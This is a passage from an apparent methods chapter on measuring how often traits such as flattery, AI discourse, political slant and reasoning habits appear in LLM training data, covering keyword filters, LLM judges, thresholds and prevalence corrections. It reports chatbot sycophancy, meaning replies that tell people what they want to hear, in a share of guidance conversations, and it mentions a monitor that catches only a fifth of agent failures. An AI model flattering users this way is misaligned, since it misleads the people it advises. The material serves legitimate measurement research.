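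In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labeled a much larger collection, 23.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, in twelve categories. Their topics follow a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System and run from broad (science) through fine (mathematics) to very fine (algebra). They checked the model that supplied the training labels by comparing its choices with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.88 for broad topics, 0.81 for fine topics and 0.64 for very fine ones. Narrowing a topic may therefore make the rate of flattery within it steadier but the estimate of the topic's share of the corpus less reliable.

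Hojel and colleagues' results for mathematics show that how well a label works depends heavily on what it is supposed to find. They took 16,199 documents from web addresses where people had judged at least 90% of the content to be mathematical. The label "Mathematics" covered 98.0% of these documents but only 0.5% of the corpus. They then labeled FineMath 3+, a dataset that other researchers had collected with a classifier for school and early undergraduate mathematics. Only 61.9% of its documents received "Mathematics" as a first or second choice. Physics and economics were common subjects among the rest.

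FineMath 3+ is an imperfect test because its classifier must have let in some pages without much mathematics. Still, a page can contain mathematics without being about mathematics, as when a physics page solves an equation. Similarly, flattery nearly always appears on pages about something else. If someone flatters a carpenter on a page about tables, a topic label identifies the subject as tables and misses the flattery.

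### A keyword list for AI discourse

Keyword lists take less compute to run than classifiers and are easier to inspect. Tice and colleagues used a list of 685 terms in nine categories to remove discussion of AI from the data for some of their models.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot | Two-stage |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates | Two-stage |
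| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | Two-stage |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Two-stage |
| Existential risk | 33 | extinction | Two-stage |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Instant |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | Redwood Research | Instant |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Instant |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | Instant |

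One term from an instant category is enough to flag a document, so an electrician's guide to substations would be flagged for the word "transformer". Under the two-stage rule, a document needs a term for an intelligent entity and a term from one of the other two-stage categories. The program ignores capitalization and searches the full text, so the two terms can be unrelated and thousands of words apart. A robot vacuum review that describes a staircase as dangerous satisfies the rule. Longer documents are more likely to match by accident. Tice and colleagues print part of a podcast transcript as an example. Most of the passage advertises a course on professional networking, and near the end a guest remarks that humans would be in endless conflict with any equally intelligent species.

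The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The first figure largely reflects the list's design rather than the share of web text that discusses AI. Tice and colleagues aimed to catch all of 230 documents they had labeled as relevant while flagging less than 10% of the training data. They deliberately favored recall over precision, so they had reason to keep broad terms as long as the total stayed under the limit. With a limit of 5% or 20%, they might have written a different list and obtained a different percentage from the same corpus.

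To turn 9.30% into a prevalence, an analyst would need to know the list's precision and recall. Assuming the list missed nothing, the prevalence would be 1.9% if 20% of the flagged text was about AI, and 7.4% if 80% was. High recall alone doesn't narrow the range much. When Hojel and colleagues tested a simple word-based classifier for mathematics at a low threshold, it found 98.5% of the vetted mathematical pages, about as many as their topic label did, but it selected 47.9% of the corpus, compared with 0.5% for the label.

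The blocklist's recall is also uncertain. Tice and colleagues labeled 529 documents by hand and aimed for the list to find all 230 relevant ones. Its success on those documents doesn't show how it performs on new text, because they could add a term to catch any document the list missed. If the 230 had instead been a fresh random sample of relevant documents, finding all of them would suggest with 95% confidence that the list misses no more than about 1.3% of them.

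The choice of test documents may also make the keyword list look more accurate than it is. Most of the 529 were DCLM documents containing science-fiction terms, articles from LessWrong (a forum where AI risk is a frequent subject) or items from a collection of AI safety literature. A list that includes "Skynet" and "Redwood Research" should work well on such text, but it might miss a short story about a house that locks its owner out if the writer never uses a technical word. A search for science-fiction terms could easily miss that story too, so it would be unlikely to enter the test set. All 230 relevant documents depicted conflict between humans and non-human intelligences, so they provide little evidence about recall for friendly or neutral accounts of AI.

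Even a perfect list of this kind would find only text about AI. The gushing chatbot reply that Eli pasted into Ana's thread contains only praise and writing tips, so the blocklist would miss it unless another post in the document mentioned AI.

The unit behind the 9.30% is unclear too. Tice and colleagues describe flagging documents, but they give the size of the filtered data in tokens: 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion for pretraining and 46.6 billion out of 50 billion for midtraining. These figures imply that filtering removed 9.3% of the pretraining tokens, which matches the reported percentage, but only 6.8% of the midtraining tokens, compared with the reported 7.88%. The 7.88% may be a share of documents, if the flagged documents were shorter than average. Or 46.6 may be a misprint for 46.06, since removing 7.88% of 50 billion tokens would leave 46.06 billion. It is therefore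 safer to describe the 9.30% as a share of the data than as a share of documents.

### Keywords followed by a classifier

A second stage that reads the flagged documents can remove many of the false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for biology that might be relevant to making weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes the filter, and 91.58% of their pretraining documents passed this way. A classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model, judges the rest. It was trained on 198,184 labeled examples, including biology documents labeled by experts. They estimate that running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, because it reads so few documents.

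O'Brien and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on the data for a later training stage. Keywords alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and keywords followed by the classifier removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared 47% of the documents the keywords had flagged. If its judgments were right, a count based on keywords alone would have been almost double the correct figure. For the main pretraining data, they chose to remove everything the keywords flagged, so the 8.42% removed there is also a keyword total, not an estimate of how much dangerous biology the corpus contains.

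The classifier can't recover a relevant document that the keywords missed, so the filter's recall is the keywords' recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on the relevant documents that reach it. If the keywords find 95% of the relevant documents and the classifier recognizes 90% of those, the filter finds about 86%. If the keywords find only 10% of the flattering documents, the filter finds at most 10%, even with a perfect classifier.

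This design suits a technical subject because its vocabulary is hard to avoid. Someone explaining how a virus became more transmissible has to name the virus, the mutation or the laboratory method. Relevant documents are also likely to contain several of these terms, so requiring two excludes few of them. The 91.58% of documents that nobody inspects should therefore contain very little of the target. Flattery has no such vocabulary and can occur on a page about anything. If 1% of the uninspected documents contained flattery, they would make up 0.92% of the whole corpus and never reach the classifier.

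Removing biology text limited what O'Brien and colleagues' models knew, while other researchers had mixed results from removing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, whereas a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge. Their biology experiments don't test this idea for traits like flattery. But if the sources of a trait are scattered across the corpus, they will be hard to find with a keyword list, whether to remove or count them.

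Keywords are more promising for finding AI self-description than for finding flattery. A chatbot describing itself will often use a word such as "AI" or "model", so a broad keyword list could find many of these passages. A classifier could then discard journalism and technical papers about AI. The list would still miss a fictional robot that calls itself only "your faithful servant".

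## How is a classifier for a disposition built and checked?

A classifier that uses the whole passage can sometimes distinguish a flattering comment from a complaint about flattery, which a keyword list can't do. Large language models (LLMs) have made classifiers much easier to build, because an analyst can define flattery and prompt a model to label passages by that definition. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge.

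A good judge is too slow to run on a whole corpus, so the analyst uses its labels to train a small, fast model. First, people label some passages by the written definition, and the analyst tests the judge against their labels. The judge then labels a larger set of passages, and the analyst trains the small model on that set. The small model scores every passage in the corpus, and the analyst chooses the score above which a passage counts as flagged. Finally, people label a fresh set of passages to measure the errors.

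### Writing the definition

A codebook contains the definition and a list of borderline cases with a decision on each. For example, the earlier definition of flattery is praise that aims to please and doesn't depend on the quality of the work. A shop's web page addressed to "discerning readers like you" fits, since the shop praises every visitor. A professor's glowing letter recommending a mediocre student to an employer is harder to classify. The praise doesn't depend on the student's work, but the student may never see the letter. The definition doesn't specify who has to be pleased, so the analyst needs to add that the praise must be addressed to the person praised.

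This precision matters even more for model judges than for human labelers, who can ask when they are confused. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes a prompt for counting the steps in which a model checks its answer to a math problem. The prompt lists "Too high!" and "This works!" as examples of implicit verification, but its instruction is to find instances where the response "explicitly checks the current result". Two judges could both follow the prompt and disagree about whether to count "This works!".

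A definition can also depend on situations that rarely occur in a corpus. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in the replies of its chatbot Claude. From about 639,000 conversations, Anthropic selected roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 automatically graded whether the chatbot was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, but the post doesn't report the rate of agreement.

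The 9% is a rate per occasion, because every conversation in the denominator includes a request for guidance. Only about 6% of all conversations included such a request, so sycophantic guidance made up about 0.5% of the total. On most web pages, nobody asks for guidance. A recipe, for example, has no user to challenge the cook, so the question of whether she kept her position doesn't apply. A judge forced to answer yes or no will presumably mark the recipe as not sycophantic, and the overall figure will mostly reflect how few pages contain a request for advice. An analyst using this rubric on a corpus should first have the judge decide whether a passage contains an occasion for sycophancy, and apply the rubric only if it does.

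### Human labels and their agreement

At least two people should label the same passages independently, so that the analyst can see whether the codebook leads them to the same answers. Simple percentage agreement is misleading for rare traits. Suppose two labelers each mark 10% of posts as flattering and agree on 92% of all posts. If they had marked posts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

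κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest corpus studies of this kind. It covers political stances, which, like dispositions, have no fixed wording. Two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and decided whether each one supported, opposed or took no position on eight policy issues. Their kappa averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection. The annotator with more experience in political science settled disagreements, so the labels for the harder issues depend heavily on one person's reading. This much disagreement also makes a judge's score against the labels hard to interpret,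 because some of the judge's apparent errors may be defensible.

Ceron and colleagues paid one annotator 15 euros an hour for 22 hours of work. Answering eight questions about each document took about 6.6 minutes and cost about 1.65 euros.

### Testing a judge

Before classifying stances on particular issues, Ceron and colleagues used judges to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They tested 14 prompts on five models, using 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had rated for political slant. They scored each combination of prompt and model by its average F1 over the three labels, where F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

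The choice of prompt affected some judges far more than others. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.71 and 0.72 with four of the prompts but between 0.51 and 0.54 with the other ten. GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 0.70 with every prompt except one, with which it scored 0.49. That same prompt gave Llama its best score, 0.72. An analyst who switches judges therefore needs to test the prompt again.

The final classifier combined two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. If one labeled a document left or right and the other labeled it neutral, the classifier used the political label. If one chose left and the other right, it used Gemma's label. Each model alone found about half of the left-leaning articles, and the combination found 59%. However, the share of neutral articles labeled as political rose from about 10% to 14%. Ceron and colleagues accepted this increase because a later step, in which another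 judge classified stances on particular issues, could remove some of the false positives.

A prompt can also influence the frequency a study is meant to measure. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) includes a prompt asking a judge whether a math solution contains backtracking, meaning that the solver suspects an error and redoes a step. The prompt adds, "We expect that only 10% of solutions will contain backtracking." This might keep the judge from reporting backtracking too often, but it could also pull the measured share toward 10% whatever the true share is. A prompt for measuring prevalence should leave out the expected frequency.

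Comparing two judges takes little effort, but they can disagree about the definition as well as about individual texts. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic compares its Claude grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts designed to measure whether models treat opposing political views even-handedly. The graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, because both may make the same mistake, such as treating all enthusiastic praise as flattery.

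A comparison with human labels is better evidence, if the labeled set contains enough examples of the trait. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort more than 37,000 steps of machine-written reasoning into four kinds, including verification and backtracking, and people checked a random sample of 200. If 3% of the steps were backtracking, that sample would include only about six cases. Checking 200 steps is enough to show whether the judge is usually right overall, but six cases would reveal very little about how well the judge recognizes backtracking.

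### Training a small model to read the whole corpus

Distillation trains a small model (the tagger) to reproduce the labels of a large model (the judge). WebOrganizer used it to build its topic and format classifiers. The tagger copies many of the judge's mistakes and adds its own, so high agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the tagger would agree with people.

Results are mixed on whether small trained models do better than prompted ones. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) predicted writers' personality, empathy, moral values and demographic traits from their texts. Their trained classifiers beat Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model prompted without examples, on every trait. In the political study, however, Ceron and colleagues trained two versions of ModernBERT for the task that scored only 0.50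 and 0.59, while the much larger judges scored above 0.70 with the best prompts.

The different targets may explain part of this. Sourati and colleagues took most of the traits from questionnaires that the writers had filled in. A person who scores high on empathy can write a text that shows none, so the link between text and label is weak, and a model probably has to learn it from examples. Even the trained classifiers reached F1 scores of just 0.35 to 0.69, depending on the trait. A political stance is more often visible in the text itself, where a large model can recognize it from a description. Flattery is closer to the political case. These results are a reason to test both kinds of model. They also show that identifying people who tend to flatter is a different task from identifying flattery in a text.

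The cost of each option depends on how much text it processes. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours to label 100,000 documents on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The web pages in Dolma 3 average about 830 tokens, so a trillion tokens is about 1.2 billion pages. The table assumes that these pages are labeled at the same speed as Ceron and colleagues' documents, that a GPU rents for $2 an hour, and that a tagger with 270 million parameters needs one-hundredth of the computation of a judge with 27 billion.

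| Task | Documents | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a sample | 200,000 | 2 days | About $100 |
| Judge a trillion tokens | 1.2 billion | 33 years | About $580,000 |
| Run a small tagger on a trillion tokens | 1.2 billion | 4 months | About $5,800 |

Human labels can cost more than the tagger. At the annotator's pace and pay in the political study, having two people label 2,000 documents would take 440 hours and cost 6,600 euros. That study asked eight questions per document, so asking only one would take less time.

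Judging a sample is usually enough to estimate a frequency. If the judge flags 1% of 200,000 random documents, the sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points either way. Tagging every document would remove that error but not the judge's mistakes. Full tagging is worth the expense when the analyst needs the documents themselves, for example to remove them from training, or when the trait is so rare that a sample would contain only a few cases.

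### The threshold and the final test

A tagger gives each passage a score, often between 0 and 1, and the analyst has to choose the threshold for flagging it. Take the earlier example of 10,000 forum posts, of which 200 are flattering. One tagger might give these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 12% | 13.6% | 13% |
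| 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 6.4% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 62% |

The true prevalence is 2% throughout, but the flagged share varies tenfold. A flagged share means little unless the analyst also reports the threshold and its error rates.

Analysts usually choose the threshold and revise the prompt using results on labeled passages. As with the blocklist for AI discourse, good results on those passages don't show how well the classifier handles new text, so the final test needs passages that weren't used in any earlier decision.

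A test set drawn at random from the whole corpus is inefficient for rare traits. If 2% of posts are flattering, 500 random posts contain about ten flattering ones. A classifier that finds seven of the ten could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Analysts therefore usually label separate random samples of the posts the classifier flagged and those it didn't, and record what share of the corpus each group makes up. They can then use the measured errors to correct the flagged share.

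### Reasoning habits in mathematical text

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted four problem-solving habits in pretraining data: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the desired result toward the starting point).

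Gandhi and colleagues became interested in these habits because two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by different amounts when trained on a game called Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already used all four habits much more often than Llama. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 worked examples of the habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

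To measure how often pretraining text shows habits such as backtracking and verification, Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to judge 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. For each habit, they gave the model examples and asked it to count the distinct occurrences in a document. They chart the average counts per document but don't state the values in the text, where they report only that such habits "appear infrequently".

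They report no comparison of the judge's labels with human labels, so the size of its errors is unknown. Counting is harder than answering yes or no, because the judge has to decide whether checking three terms of one equation is one verification or three. The average count per document also tends to rise with page length. Polished mathematics may contain especially little backtracking, since authors tend to delete failed attempts before publishing.

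Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether more exposure to the habits would help Llama. They used the judge to divide documents from OpenWebMath into a set that showed the habits and a control set that showed very little of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. They continued Llama's pretraining on one of the sets and then trained it on Countdown. Llama did about as well as Qwen after pretraining on the set that showed the habits, but improved only a little after pretraining on the control set.

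This is good evidence that training text containing the habits can help a model, but weak evidence that the judge measured the habits correctly. The rewriting instructions required the thoughts to show the habits in the behavior-rich set but not in the control set, so the two sets could have differed even if the judge had sorted the documents at random. The experiment also doesn't show how much a model would learn from the original pages at their natural frequency.

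### Political leaning in training corpora

Ceron and colleagues validated their classifiers more thoroughly and applied them to several corpora. They used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample in a single pass through a corpus, to select 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded subsets devoted to code or mathematics and documents that weren't in English, so the shares below apply only to the remaining text.

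| Dataset | Use | Documents classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | Post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
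| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training datasets contain less political text, but that text leans further left. For Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 1.73 to 1.82. This interval accounts only for sampling error. On the news articles, the classifier found 75% of right-leaning documents but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If its recall were the same on Dolma 3 and it made no other errors, the true ratio would be about 2.25, far outside the interval.

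The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. The classifier labeled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right, but it flagged only 6% of Dolma 3, so its false-positive rate must be lower on ordinary web pages than on news. If the rate on web pages were 3%, nearly half of the flagged documents in Dolma 3 would be false positives.

Their second test set, drawn from the 200 hand-labeled Dolma documents, contained 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents but no neutral ones that the classifier could have wrongly flagged. The classifier's precision on this set, 97% for left-leaning documents and 85% for right-leaning ones, therefore measures only how often it confused left with right.

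Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by counting documents from each news outlet. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This supports the direction of the imbalance, though their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

They then used GPT-5.4 mini to classify stances on the eight policy issues. On the hand-labeled documents, its precision averaged 78% and its recall 84%. From its labels they calculated a score for each issue:

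stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the Dolma version used for OLMo 2, for example, 4,219 sampled documents supported a liberal society, meaning civil rights and protections for minorities, and 1,137 opposed it. The score is the difference between these counts divided by their sum, which is 3,082/5,356, or 0.58. Like a rate per occasion, it excludes documents that take no position.

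Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements and compared the models' stances with those in their training data. The correlation across the eight issues averaged 0.88, but for Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's stances would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The correlations therefore can't show that each model learned its stances from the frequencies in its own data, and Ceron and colleagues describe them only as associations.

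### Common ways for a classifier to fail

Classifiers can respond to topic words instead of the disposition. The political prompt lists "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning terms and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning ones. Estate tax is the ordinary legal name, so a judge that relied too heavily on the list might classify an accountant's guide to inheritance as left-leaning. The backtracking prompt lists "actually" and "wait" as likely signs, but writers also use these words when they aren't correcting anything. An analyst can test for this problem by replacing such words in passages without changing the meaning, then checking whether the labels stay the same.

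Long documents are also a problem because many small taggers process only a limited amount of text. A tagger that processes only the first 8,192 tokens would cover less than 8% of an average book in Dolma. It would flag the whole book for a fawning dedication on the first page but miss any fawning in later chapters. Splitting documents into passages avoids this, though each passage then needs enough surrounding text to show who is speaking to whom.

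Missing context also makes irony and quotation hard to classify. A satirist who writes "Our wise council has once again protected us from affordable housing" is mocking the council, but the sentence alone looks like praise. A court transcript may quote a swindler's compliments to his victim. These count as flattery if the codebook includes quoted speech, but the prompt must state that rule for a model judge to follow it. A random sample may contain almost no ironic or quoted passages, so the test set should include enough of them to measure these errors separately.

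The most serious problem for dispositions may be that the available training examples often come from chatbots. A sycophancy classifier trained on chatbot replies could learn that flattery comes at the start of a reply, addresses the reader as "you" and leads into a list of suggestions. It might recognize the gushing reply that Eli pasted into Ana's thread but miss a courtier's flattering letter to a duke, and it could flag a cheerful customer-service page that contains no flattery. The political classifier's recall for left-leaning documents was 59% on news articles and 81% on the Dolma test set, so performance can vary considerably between kinds of text. An analyst should therefore measure precision and recall separately for forums, blogs, fiction and other major sources before comparing how much flattery they contain.

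## How do imperfect tags become an estimate of frequency?

To estimate prevalence from the share of documents a tagger flags, an analyst needs human labels on some documents to measure the tagger's errors. The estimate and its error bar depend on which documents people label and how the analyst combines those labels with the tags.

### The base-rate problem

In the earlier forum example, a false-positive rate of 5% produced more false flags than correct ones. This is the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as the trait gets rarer. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus contain flattery, and a tagger has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 0.9% of all documents (90% of the 1%) and wrongly flags another 4.95% (5% of the 99%). The tagger therefore flags 5.85% of documents, nearly six times the true prevalence, and only 15% of its flags are right. For half of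 them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

### Correcting the flagged share

If the analyst knows both error rates, a little algebra recovers the prevalence. Every flag is either correct or false, so

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

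In the example, this is (5.85% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 0.85%/85% = 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The correction is fragile when the trait is rare, because it subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. The table shows what happens if the analyst assumes a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall but the tagger's real error rates differ. The true prevalence is 1% in every row.

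| Real false-positive rate | Real recall | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 90% | 6.35% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 90% | 4.86% | −0.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.75% | 0.9% |

A mistake of half a point in the false-positive rate raises the estimate by more than half, while a mistake of ten points in the recall hardly matters. The formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, shows why:

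variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × A(1 − A)/m₀ + P² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − A)²

Here P is the prevalence and F is the flagged share among n tagged documents. A is the false-positive rate, measured on m₀ labeled documents without flattery, and R is the recall, measured on m₁ labeled documents with it. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula multiplies the variance of the false-positive rate by 0.98 and the variance of the recall by 0.0001. The total variance grows rapidly as the recall approaches the false-positive rate. When the two are equal, the tags can't distinguish documents with flattery from those without it.

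Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's recall at 94% and its false-positive rate at 3%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and about −1% if two had.

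Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share at any prevalence. Some analysts replace negative values with zero. It's better to report the uncorrected figure too, because a zero on its own looks like evidence that the trait is absent.

The correction can't help when a tagger with low recall flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure and raised no flags in one batch. Dividing zero flags by any recall gives an estimate of zero, whether the batch contained many failures or none.

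For rare traits, hand labels alone are often more efficient than a corrected tagger. To estimate a prevalence of 1% to within half a percentage point, the analyst in the example would need about 9,900 labeled documents without flattery just to measure the false-positive rate. Labeling about 1,500 random documents without using the tagger would give the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge does better than the same number of hand labels, assuming the judge can tag unlimited text. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 90%, this requires a false-positive rate below about 0.7%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, and none met the condition, even though the outcomes were much more evenly balanced.

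### Labeling flagged and unflagged documents

A more reliable approach, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, is to label separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged documents. Because the labels come from the corpus itself, the analyst doesn't have to assume that error rates measured elsewhere apply to it.

Suppose a tagger flags 10,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a corpus. People label 500 documents from each group and find flattery in 300 of the flagged ones (60%) and 2 of the unflagged ones (0.4%). Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives an estimated 6,000 flagged and 3,960 unflagged documents that contain flattery.

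| Group | Documents | Flattering, out of 500 | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 5,600 to 6,400 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 2 | 3,960 | 500 to 14,000 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | | 9,960 | 6,500 to 20,000 |

The estimated prevalence is 1.0%, with an interval from about 0.65% to 2.0%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the documents the tagger didn't flag. Each flattering document in the flagged sample represents 20 documents in the corpus, but each one in the unflagged sample represents 1,980. If the unflagged sample had happened to include one more flattering document, the estimated total would have been a fifth higher.

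The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails with so few cases. For 2 in 500 it gives −0.15% to 0.95%, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit. The table's interval for the unflagged group, 0.05% to 1.4%, uses an exact method, which includes every rate reasonably compatible with finding two cases. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that exact intervals often contain the true value more often than their stated level, so they can be wider than necessary. The correction for known error rates has a similar problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* says Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures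 to each count. In their simulations, it contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

The same samples also give an estimate of the tagger's recall. In the invented corpus, recall is 6,000/9,960, or 60%, but given the interval for the unflagged group, it could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Webber warns that a small sample may contain no relevant documents from the unflagged group, which makes recall look perfect. If the labelers had found none in 500, that group could still have contained about 5,900 flattering documents, and recall could have been as low as 50%.

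Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search millions of documents for evidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes software vendors for advertising samples with a "margin of error of ±5%", which means 385 random documents. That margin doesn't apply to recall, because recall depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. In the invented corpus, 385 random documents would include about four flattering ones.

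### Dividing the labeling budget

Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged documents is rarely the best way to estimate prevalence. Neyman allocation sets the number of labels for each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) explains that this puts more labels into large groups where the answers vary.

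The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label with a rate of p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 for the flagged documents and 0.063 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying each by its group size gives about 4,900 and 62,500, so only 7% of the labels should go to flagged documents.

| Use of 1,000 labels | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Random documents, ignoring the tagger | 3,140 |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 2,800 |
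| 73 flagged and 927 unflagged | 2,130 |

The best way to divide the labels between flagged and unflagged documents depends on rates that the analyst doesn't know in advance. Here that uncertainty doesn't change the advice much, because the flagged documents should get between about 4% and 18% of the labels for any rate in the unflagged group's interval. An analyst who also wants a good estimate of precision will need to label more flagged documents.

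Dividing the unflagged documents into groups by classifier score can reduce the standard error further. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) uses scores this way to estimate how much of the harmful content on a platform its moderation system catches. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged documents scored just below the threshold, and these include 3,500 of the 3,960 unflagged flattering documents. Treating these 40,000 as a third group and dividing the 1,000 labels optimally among the three groups would reduce the standard error to about 1,170.

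However, about 560 of those labels would go to the remaining 950,000 documents, of which only 460 are flattering. The labelers would find no flattering documents in that sample three times out of four. That result is compatible with up to about 5,000 flattering documents in the group. The smaller standard error therefore depends on trusting the tagger's low scores, and an analyst who doesn't trust them has to label many more documents.

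Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on datasets that people had already fully labeled, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. They recommend starting with about ten score bands and labeling each in proportion to its size. Other allocations sometimes did better, but they increased the error when a judge was confident about items on which the human answers varied. Choosing the allocation from a small pilot round can also bias the result if the pilot labels go into the final estimate, and ordinary 95% intervals calculated this way contained the right answer only 88% to 94% of the time. Their datasets mostly measured which of two replies people preferred, so they provide little evidence about traits as rare as 1%. In the invented corpus, proportional labeling would assign only ten labels to flagged documents and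 produce a standard error of about 2,520, compared with 2,130 for the best allocation.

### Prediction-powered inference

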